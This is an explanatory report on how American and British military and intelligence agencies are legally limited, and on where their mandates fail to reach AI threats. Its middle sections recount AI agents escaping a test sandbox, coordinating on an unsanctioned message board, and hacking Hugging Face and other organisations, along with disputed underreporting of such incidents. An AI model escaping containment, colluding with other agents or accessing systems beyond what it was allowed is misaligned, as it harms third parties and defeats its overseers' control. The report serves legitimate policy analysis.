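# Military and intelligence agencies as protectors against AI threats, and the limits on their own use of AI

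## Why the protecting agencies are themselves kept under limits

Governments now ask their armed forces and intelligence agencies to protect citizens from artificial intelligence (AI) used by criminals or hostile states, and from AI systems that act on their own, outside their operators' control. The same agencies are buying the most capable AI for their own work. Democracies placed legal limits on them long before this, because a body strong enough to protect a population can also spy on and coerce it.

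### The agencies and the lines between them

No democracy gives the whole job of protection to one body. The main American and British ones divide it roughly as follows.

| Kind of agency | What it does | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Fight foreign enemies, on computer networks as well as on land, at sea and in the air | Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command | Army, Royal Navy, Royal Air Force, National Cyber Force |
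| Foreign intelligence | Find out in secret what governments and groups abroad are doing | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), National Security Agency (NSA) | Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), GCHQ |
| Domestic security | Look for spies, terrorists and saboteurs inside the country | Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Security Service (MI5) |
| Police | Investigate crimes and bring suspects to court | FBI, state and local police | Local forces, National Crime Agency |
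| Civilian cyber agencies | Warn companies and public bodies about attacks and help them secure their computers | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | National Cyber Security Centre |

The real organisations fit these rows imperfectly. The FBI is both a police force and a domestic security service, whereas MI5 has no power of arrest and has to call in the police. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and also secures the American government's own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is a branch of GCHQ, the interception agency. The Director of National Intelligence heads the American intelligence community, which has 18 agencies. According to the *Leadership* page of the director's office (ODNI), Jay Clayton has held the post since August 2026, and his duties include ensuring that every agency obeys the Constitution and the law.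 The same official therefore leads the spying and answers for its legality, which is one reason legislatures and courts want checks of their own.

Each agency works under a legal mandate that states its purpose, whom it may act against and what methods it may use. Democratic control depends heavily on two divisions in these mandates.

One limit separates foreign from domestic work. Abroad, a state wants its spies to intercept communications, bribe people and break into places, even when nobody suspects the targets of a crime. At home, the same methods would make citizens' rights against search worthless. Another worry is political, because a secret service takes its orders from the people in office, who could use it against their rivals if it were allowed to spy on citizens.

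When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it denied the agency any "police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal security functions". *The Sources of CIA Authority*, part of the Rockefeller Commission's 1975 presidential inquiry into the agency's domestic activities, traces the debate behind those words. Representative Clarence Brown wanted good foreign intelligence but refused to let any president have "a gestapo of his own". General Hoyt Vandenberg, who ran the CIA's predecessor, assured him that the bill could not affect Americans' privileges because it concerned only foreign intelligence. The members objected to the CIA collecting information about Americans, but not to all collection inside the United States. Allen Dulles, a future director of the agency, pointed out that American businessmen came home from abroad knowing a great deal, and the members had no objection to the CIA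 asking them about it in New York or Chicago.

The other division separates soldiers from police. An army trains to defeat an enemy by force, while a police officer gathers evidence for a court that may acquit the suspect. A ruler who can use troops to enforce ordinary law can also use them to stay in power against the people's will, and the founders of the United States remembered the British soldiers who had shot protesters in Boston in 1770. The main American statute, the Posse Comitatus Act, dates from 1878. Anyone who wilfully uses the Army or the Air Force "to execute the laws" without express authority from the Constitution or Congress faces up to two years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018). Congress has granted such authority many times. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* describes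 the Insurrection Act, which lets a president deploy troops at home, as the most important exception.

### What the agencies did to citizens

Both divisions were in force throughout the 1950s and 1960s, and the agencies regularly crossed them. In January 1970, according to Wikipedia's *Church Committee* article, an Army intelligence officer, Christopher Pyle, revealed that the Army was spying on civilians. In December 1974, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War. The next month, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an investigating committee, chaired by Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* records that the committee interviewed some 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents.

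The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes what US intelligence agencies had done at home. The CIA, which had no internal security functions, opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. In a separate programme, Operation CHAOS, it indexed some 300,000 people and kept files on about 7,200 Americans. Army intelligence had files on an estimated 100,000 Americans. Its agents infiltrated a coalition of church youth groups in Colorado and attended a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because a local "dissident" might be there.

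The NSA's part was less visible. Under Project SHAMROCK, which began in 1947, three telegraph companies secretly supplied millions of private telegrams sent from, to or through the United States. Between 1967 and 1973 the agency also used a "watch list", Project MINARET, to pick out the overseas communications of named people without a warrant. The National Constitution Center's *Looking Back at the Church Committee* names Muhammad Ali, Martin Luther King and Senator Church himself among those on it. Opening the public hearings published as the Church Committee's *The National Security Agency and Fourth Amendment Rights* (1976), Church noted that no statute had established the NSA or defined what it could do. Its only charter was a set of executive directives that did not define precisely what information it could collect.

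The FBI held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at its headquarters, and it also acted against the people it watched. Its COINTELPRO programme set out to "disrupt" groups and "neutralize" individuals. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as informants, which exposed those members to attack. They bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms and sent him a recording, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release it unless he killed himself.

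The committee concluded that the abuses went on for so long in large part because they were secret. Earlier repression, such as the wartime detention of 120,000 Japanese Americans, had been open, and its victims could at least go to court. People whom an agency harmed covertly might never suspect that their government was responsible. Senator Philip Hart, a committee member, admitted that his family had told him for years what the FBI was doing and that he had assured them they were wrong.

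The law did little to restrain the agencies. CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal and worried mainly about the "flap potential" if it came out. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, Democratic and Republican, let agencies supply political intelligence, and some encouraged it. The targets also widened. Tom Charles Huston, who had coordinated a 1970 plan for more illegal domestic spying, described the risk of moving from "the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and from there to the kid with the wrong bumper sticker.

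The Church Committee also asked what the country had gained from domestic intelligence. Congress's auditors estimated that of 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, 1.3 percent ended in a conviction and about 2 percent gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or not. The FBI thought these figures unfair because they left out investigations of groups, but the auditors replied that their sample of group files showed much the same. Some of the work had saved lives, however. One informant reported a plan to ambush police officers, and others uncovered a plot to dynamite two city blocks. The committee therefore proposed keeping domestic intelligence but confining investigations to conduct, as opposed to ideas and associations. It doubted that exposing past abuses would be enough to prevent new ones.

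The committee's vice-chairman, the Republican John Tower, opposed any public hearing on the NSA. He argued that the inquiry had found only two major abuses there in 23 years, both already over, and that it was more important to learn who had put names on the watch list than how the agency had carried out its orders. The second point is fair, but it is hard to see how the public could have pursued that question without first learning that the list existed.

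### The controls that followed

The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House of Representatives followed in 1977. Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines for the FBI's domestic investigations. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which requires a warrant for wiretaps that gather foreign intelligence inside the United States. The warrants come from a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which sits in secret. (Section 702, added in 2008, allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants.)

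Presidents also wrote rules for the intelligence agencies. In 1981 Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter's Executive Order 12036 with Executive Order 12333, which, as amended, still sets the basic rules for American intelligence. It assigns the agencies their duties and lets them collect information about "US persons" (broadly, citizens, lawful permanent residents and American organisations) only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved.

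Some of these controls are easier to change than others. Only Congress can change FISA, but a president can rewrite an executive order alone, as the short life of Carter's order shows. Nearly all of the controls operate in secret. A few legislators and judges with security clearances monitor the agencies on the public's behalf, and the public has to trust that they see enough.

### Three kinds of AI threat

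The agencies that emerged from these reforms now face threats from AI, which fall into three kinds.

People can use AI to attack computer systems. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told a House subcommittee in June 2026 how the tools have changed. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can already read a program and list its faults. Developers turn it into an "agent" by adding software that lets it write code, run it, read the error messages and try again until the code works. Finding security flaws used to take rare skill, and Guariglia said that such agents have dramatically reduced the skill required (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, 2026). Defenders can use them too, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

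Hostile states can use the same tools for espionage or sabotage. They have more money and patience than criminals do, and foreign police cannot arrest their operators. They can also use AI to find people. Guariglia describes how the Chinese government combines social media monitoring, surveillance cameras and facial recognition to locate dissidents. His example concerns a state's own population, but a government with comparable data on foreigners could presumably search that too.

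The remaining threat is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its authorised scope and its operators cannot promptly stop or correct it. Suppose a company tells an agent to test the defences of one network and the agent breaks into another. The damage may look just like the work of a criminal or a foreign power, but there may be nobody who intended it and so nobody to deter. Mandates that divide threats into foreign and domestic, or into crime and war, assume that a person or state is responsible for the attack.

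### Why AI makes the old problem harder

An agency is useful against any of these threats largely because of its access to information and its ability to work in secret. It may need to inspect network traffic, or the personal data among which an attacker hides, and it cannot publish its methods without helping the attacker evade them. The case for secrecy is serious. The NSA's director, General Lew Allen, reminded the Church Committee that intercepted messages had allowed the Americans to surprise Japan at the Battle of Midway, and Japan would hardly have kept using codes that it knew the Americans could read. But access and secrecy also kept the mail opening and the telegram collection hidden for two decades or more. A government cannot remove them without weakening the protection, but leaving them unchecked invites abuse.

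Software flaws are a small example of this conflict. An agency that discovers one can tell the manufacturer, so that everyone gets a fix, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The NSA kept several, including one known as EternalBlue, and Guariglia recounts that criminals and hostile states later found and used them. He argues that AI strengthens the case for disclosure, because the easier it becomes to search for flaws, the more likely someone else is to find the same one.

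AI also weakens a protection that was never written into law, which is the amount of labor surveillance used to take. In a sample of the FBI's domestic cases from the 1970s, 83 percent involved informants and only 5 percent electronic surveillance, so most spying required someone to be present and an officer to read the reports. Smartphones and commercial data have since made information much easier to collect, and AI now makes it much easier to read. In Guariglia's example, a model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from visits to its website, reactions to its posts and the position of a phone during prayers. An agency could do this without having an officer follow the person or showing a judge evidence of a crime.

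An agency with fewer people also has fewer who might refuse orders or disclose what it is doing. How much protection such people provided in the past is debatable. The Church Committee's evidence on refusal is discouraging. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years, testified that he had never heard anyone there, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful. When one field office concluded that an adviser to Martin Luther King was not a Communist sympathiser, headquarters told it to keep investigating because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-Communist.

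Leaks did more to check the agencies. *Latest Domestic Surveillance Issues Conjure Up Church Committee's Probe* (Welna, 2015) reports that the committee's work began with secrets that had reached the newspapers. This human check was slow and often failed, and SHAMROCK lasted 28 years, but it eventually brought the agencies before the Senate. It depends on people who are willing to go to a reporter, which software that sorts messages will not do. The same reasoning applies to force, because anyone who seizes power has so far needed soldiers and officials willing to go along, and AI might one day replace them.

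Keeping an official in the process may not restore what is lost. Guariglia warns that staff who lack the time or interest to verify a system's conclusions will approve them anyway, and that in secret work neither the public nor lawmakers will learn when the system was wrong. The EFF campaigns against government surveillance, and his testimony offers no measurements from inside an intelligence agency, which the same secrecy would make very hard for an outsider to obtain.

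## Which legal mandates reach AI threats, and where they run out

A public agency may be able to detect an AI threat but have no legal authority to act on it. It may do only what a statute or one of the president's constitutional powers authorizes. For most American intelligence agencies, that authority depends on a connection to a foreign government or a foreign person, which may not exist when an AI system escapes from a laboratory in California.

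### How to read a mandate

Whether an agency may act against an AI threat usually depends on its purpose, whom it may target, where it may operate, and what methods it may use. It must meet all four conditions. If hackers working for the Chinese military use a frontier model to break into an American power company, the NSA may intercept their messages, because the purpose is foreign intelligence, the targets are foreigners living abroad, and the agency's rules allow interception. The NSA may not intercept the messages of American students in Ohio who use the same model to do the same damage. That case belongs to the FBI, which needs a suspected crime to investigate and a judge's warrant for a wiretap.

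The same test gives these results for the main American agencies.

| Agency | Purpose | Target and place | What it can make an American AI company do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Intercept foreign communications; secure classified and military networks | Foreign powers and people abroad; the government's own systems | Help it watch foreign targets |
| Cyber Command | Carry out military operations on computer networks | Chiefly foreign powers | Nothing |
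| CIA | Gather intelligence from human sources and analyse it | Chiefly foreigners abroad | Nothing |
| FBI | Investigate federal crimes; catch spies and terrorists | Suspects inside the United States and, in some cases, abroad | Hand over evidence, under a warrant or a grand jury's subpoena |
| CISA | Defend civilian federal networks; advise operators of critical infrastructure | Computer systems in the United States | Very little, beyond helping to identify the owner of a vulnerable system |
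| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinate the intelligence agencies | No targets of its own | Nothing |

The legal definitions require a foreign link. Under the National Security Act, foreign intelligence is information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations or persons, or about international terrorism. To get a FISA surveillance order, the government must show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702 covers only non-US persons abroad, as Clayton noted in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton*. An American company that loses control of its own software fits none of these definitions.

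Intelligence agencies can still help where their own mandates don't reach. Executive Order 12333 allows them to lend equipment and experts to other departments, so an NSA engineer could help the FBI study a runaway model under the FBI's authority. A company can also invite an agency in. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technologists who want to join the government, lists several such arrangements. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11, issued in June 2026, has the NSA's AI Security Center work with willing companies to protect their technology. An executive order from the same month has the NSA's director decide which models are advanced enough for the government to examine before release, but developers take part voluntarily. Arrangements that depend on a company's consent are of little use when the company has caused an accident and wants to keep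 it quiet.

Cyber Command's statute is slightly broader. It covers operations to defend the United States, "including" in response to attacks by a foreign power, so it could be read to cover responses to other attackers. But an operation inside an American company's network would also be subject to the legal limits on using troops at home.

The Director of National Intelligence covers the broadest subject matter but has the fewest powers. Congress defined "national intelligence" to include information gathered inside or outside the country about any threat to its people, property or interests, which could cover an accident at a domestic laboratory. But the director has no spies or interception stations. He sets priorities and passes on what the agencies have gathered under their own, narrower mandates. According to Horizon, NSPM-11 gives him the lead on prioritising the collection and analysis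 of intelligence about foreign AI. It also has him share the lead on setting up joint exchanges of data and models for national security work and on an AI curriculum for the people who do that work.

British mandates depend less on nationality. The Security Service Act 1989 gives MI5 the job of protecting national security, "in particular" against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the agents of foreign powers and attempts to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy. The words "in particular" leave the list open, and the act does not define national security, so ministers could argue that it covers a dangerous model that escaped from a laboratory by accident, with no spy or saboteur involved. MI6's mandate is narrower. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 confines it to the actions or intentions of people outside the British Islands, so it could study a laboratory in Shenzhen but probably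 not one in London.

The same act lets GCHQ monitor or interfere with communications and equipment in the interests of national security or to help prevent or detect serious crime. GCHQ may also advise organisations on protecting their information. This matters for AI accidents because its National Cyber Security Centre can help a victim before anyone knows whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign state or a piece of software.

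### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 tested the American mandates. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and cut the test environment off from the internet, except for one link through another company's software. According to Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), on 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet, and two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They carried out about 17,000 actions there in under two days. They were looking for information they needed for their task, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

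On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked by an autonomous AI agent, but it could not tell who was behind the agent. It reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the same day that he strongly believed OpenAI had had no malicious intent.

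That announcement changed which agencies had a role. While the attacker was unknown, it might have been a foreign intelligence service, and the NSA could have looked for signs of one in the foreign communications it may lawfully collect. After 21 July, the attacker and the victim were both known to be companies based in the United States. Other cyberattacks raise the same difficulty, because an agency's mandate depends on who the attacker is, and that is often the last thing victims learn.

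#### Who could investigate

The FBI did not need a foreign link to investigate, because it leads federal investigations of computer intrusions, which are crimes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The difficulty was showing intent, since the act punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen Hugging Face as a target.

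According to Mondaq's analysis, a company that deliberately switches off safeguards while leaving an outside connection open might be liable under a clause that punishes reckless damage. This argument is limited because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the unauthorised access that leads to it must still be intentional. OpenAI did intend its models to attack targets inside a test, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that this amounted to an intention to enter somebody else's servers. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, concludes that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer.

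This is a much greater obstacle to convicting someone than to investigating. A grand jury can demand documents to find out whether a crime took place, and an obvious question would have been whether any employee noticed the escape and let it continue. Yet the Los Angeles Times reported that the FBI had announced no investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that, with limited resources, the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the trade site Auton AI News had found no criminal charges by mid-October. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the 1986 act to "AI agent operators".

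#### Who could have stopped the agents

No federal agency has general power to order a company to switch off an AI model. A court can issue an injunction if asked by a state attorney general, a victim suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Anyone seeking an injunction needs to know whom to sue, and the attack was over by the time OpenAI came forward.

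The FBI can sometimes get a warrant to delete malicious software from other people's computers. In 2021 it obtained one to delete hackers' hidden access tools from hundreds of American servers whose owners had not removed them. A judge could presumably approve a similar warrant to delete copies of an escaped AI model, if the government could link the copies to a crime.

The nearest thing to a shutdown order so far came from an export-control office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a nonprofit's lawsuit seeking records about the government's AI programmes, reports that the bureau sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June 2026. Within ninety minutes, the public worldwide had lost access to two of the company's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls on 30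 June. According to the complaint, nobody had previously used this legal authority to control access to an AI model.

Horizon describes the directive as a restriction on foreign access. This export rule presumably shut down the service at home as well because the company could not separate its foreign users from its American ones in ninety minutes. The episode shows that the government can act very fast when it finds a legal basis. But the same rule would have been a poor fit for the July attack, because OpenAI was running those models in its own test, not supplying them to anyone abroad.

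#### Who did act

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its own, replaced the stolen credentials and hired forensic specialists. OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what its agents had done. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, they found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August. Four weeks earlier it had released only seven bullet points, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

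Much of the known public pressure came from officials with no national security mandate. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama AG over Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge. In September, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry and called OpenAI leaders' decisions "reckless", according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

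California went further and filed a civil suit accusing OpenAI of knowingly testing risky models in an insecure environment and misleading the public about its safety measures. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese article based on NBC News, reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had made only 27 of those incidents public. No court has tested this claim, but if it is correct, an agency that relied on public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

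Victims may not notice a break-in either. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. According to Mondaq's analysis, two of the organisations had not detected anything, so they had no reason to call the police.

### Stretching older laws

A government that wants more authority can look to statutes written for other purposes. The most discussed is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. It lets the president make companies fill government orders ahead of others, allocate materials and facilities, and demand information about industry. Its definition of "national defense" now includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the act applies to much more than weapons.

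In October 2023, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to order developers of the largest AI models to report their training plans and safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the act authorized it.

The argument for using the act is that it requires neither a foreign link nor a suspected crime. It authorizes subpoenas and inspections of records, so the government might have used it to get OpenAI's test logs within days in July 2026. The objection is that Congress granted these powers to administer a law about production. They are well suited to finding out how much steel the country can make, but using them for standing inspections of AI laboratories would create a new system of regulation.

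Shutting a model down would be harder still to justify. A president could try to use the allocation power to direct computing capacity away from a dangerous system. But he can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence. The drafters had shortages in mind, not a product that the government wants nobody to make.

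Emergency powers have similar gaps. Declaring a national emergency only lets a president use powers in other statutes, each with its own conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for sanctions, requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communications facilities, but only during a war or the threat of one. The Hugging Face attack would have met neither condition.

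A president could also act without a statute and claim that the Constitution gives them the power. Harry Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him. Congress had not authorised the seizure and had earlier declined to create such a power. A president who closed an AI company without a statute would face this precedent, although judges might be more lenient if an attack were still going on.

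### Constitutional objections to licensing and secrecy

Congress could fill many of these gaps by passing a law. One proposal would require developers to obtain a licence before they train or release a powerful model, and another would create a system for classifying dangerous AI research as secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how both would fare in American courts. Mark and Scher favour such measures, which makes their list of obstacles more credible.

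Agencies could not create a licensing scheme on their own. Under the major questions doctrine, courts refuse to read powers of great economic or political importance into vague statutes, so Congress would have to grant that power clearly. Mark and Scher also worry that rulemaking would be too slow, because federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, and several generations of models may appear in the meantime.

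Freedom of speech is another limit. A rule that requires the government's permission before someone publishes is a "prior restraint", the form of censorship that American courts distrust most. Whether this applies to AI depends partly on whether software is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him that he needed an arms-export licence. A federal district court held that his source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never produced a ruling, so the case set no binding precedent.

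Based on this dispute, Mark and Scher distinguish source code, which a researcher can read and learn from, from compiled code, which only instructs a machine. They think a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, resemble compiled code and are probably unprotected, while the algorithms behind them are probably protected. They expect a licensing scheme with clear standards and procedural safeguards to survive a legal challenge in any case.

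Classifying research would be much harder to defend. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. A judge granted a temporary ban, and the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Mark and Scher conclude that for AI research, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That seems difficult to show for a typical paper on training methods, whose danger depends on what other people build with it years later.

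### A power to protect is not a duty to protect

Even a mandate with no gaps would only permit an agency to act. American and European courts have ruled differently on whether citizens can demand protection.

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a Wisconsin county had not violated the Constitution by failing to protect four-year-old Joshua DeShaney from his father. County social workers had received repeated reports that the father was beating Joshua but left him in his father's custody. The father then beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The due process clause stops the state from taking life or liberty without fair procedures, but it does not oblige the state to protect people from each other. The majority recognised an exception for people in state custody. It also noted that the county had not created the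 danger, and some lower courts have since allowed claims where officials did.

An American whose hospital loses its computers to an AI attack therefore has no constitutional claim against agencies that could have prevented it. Congress or a state can pass a statute that creates a duty to protect. The exception for danger that officials create might apply if an agency's own AI system escaped, but that would be a new use of the exception.

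The European Court of Human Rights started from the opposite position in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. After months of warnings to the police, the teacher shot Ahmet and killed his father. The court held that the right to life sometimes obliges the authorities to protect one person from another. They breach this duty if they knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers. The Osmans lost on this point because the court found that the police had too little evidence of such a risk.

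The *Osman* test is narrow. Warnings about AI rarely identify a person who is about to die, and the duty covers only measures "within the scope" of the authorities' existing powers, so it cannot extend their mandate. A later judgment, *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), fits AI accidents better. It concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip beside a slum in Istanbul, which killed 39 people two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The court held that states must have adequate rules for dangerous activities, including private ones. If a court accepted that the most capable AI models are dangerous in this sense, a European government could be at fault for having no mandate.

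### The Super Intelligence Force

The American government has responded to these gaps mainly with a task force. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF), named after his preferred term for AI, and chose Clayton to lead it. The SIF reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

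The task force's charter charges it with planning how the government should respond to AI-enabled threats. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it will review the risks and how companies now report breaches and hacks, then recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". That phrase limits what the task force can achieve, because a president cannot give officials powers that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted.

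The charter's subject matter is very broad. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, water and biological threats. The charter also raises the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. The final report is also meant to cover civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation.

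Clayton chairs the group, although people disagree about whether an intelligence chief should. His three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, who previously advised Trump on AI, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

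The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day clock, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. At that meeting the members also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Sacks will lead it. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how they divided the rest of the work:

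- Michael leads on incident reporting and response.
- Kupor leads on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, oversee a voluntary safety accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September.

Members of Trump's AI task force discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Both already had that power in July, but the Justice Department needs a crime and the FTC generally needs an unfair or deceptive business practice, so an accident at a careful company may fall outside both agencies' authority.

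The leaders have nevertheless warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Such a warning may work on companies that depend on government contracts and goodwill. It is weaker than a legal duty, because a company can ignore it without breaking the law and a future administration can drop it. Two Democratic members of Congress have criticised the initiative on similar grounds. Lori Trahan objected that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections.

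On 5 November the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton's. Its targets are foreign states and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). All of these act deliberately, so the list does not cover an accident like the one at OpenAI, which had no hostile state or fraud behind it.

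## How agencies find, test for and counter AI threats

An agency can help counter AI threats by finding out what foreign governments are building, testing new models for dangerous abilities, warning likely victims and helping them repair their systems. It can do this without the power to arrest anyone or shut down a model. Much of this work depends on companies cooperating voluntarily, and the public can seldom check whether the work has kept anyone safe.

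### Intelligence on foreign AI

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise intelligence on foreign AI, from chips and data centres to finished applications, and on other governments' AI policies, where these threaten American security, the economy or the country's competitive position. It also makes the Secretary of State responsible for a strategy to share the findings with allies.

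A high-priority subject gets a larger share of the agencies' existing satellites, interception capacity and linguists, but the agencies gain no new legal powers. Some of the information they need is fairly easy to collect. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its power supply, and shipping records may show where advanced chips went. An unreleased model is much harder to study, because a small team can keep its files to itself. An agency would need a source on that team or a way into its computers.

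This task leaves out American developers, who make many of the leading models. Even perfect intelligence on China would not have warned agencies of the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI test. Agencies also keep most of their successes and failures in this field secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new priority has protected anyone.

### Who tests the models

The American government learns about domestic models mainly by testing them. The main civilian body for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of its science and technology ministry. The NSA's AI Security Center focuses on military and intelligence networks.

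| Body | What it examines | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Whether commercial models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons | No statute of its own; agreements with developers |
| UK AISI | Similar dangers, the strength of models' safeguards, and whether models could escape human control | No statute of its own; agreements with developers |
| NSA's AI Security Center | The security of AI used on military and intelligence networks, and threats to the companies that make it | The NSA's role as protector of national security systems; presidential orders |

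The two American bodies recently changed their names after Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls them CAISSI and the Super Intelligence Security Center.

In a typical CAISI evaluation, a developer hands over a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what it could do for someone who got around them. Specialists from other agencies can join in, and some of the work happens in classified facilities, where testers can presumably ask a model questions about weapons that they could not ask on an ordinary server. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements, so all five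 large American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

There is some evidence that this testing protects people. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI could have taken control of the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But these were ordinary security flaws that the company was glad to repair. Nobody has shown what happens when testers find a danger that a developer could remove only by giving up a profitable release.

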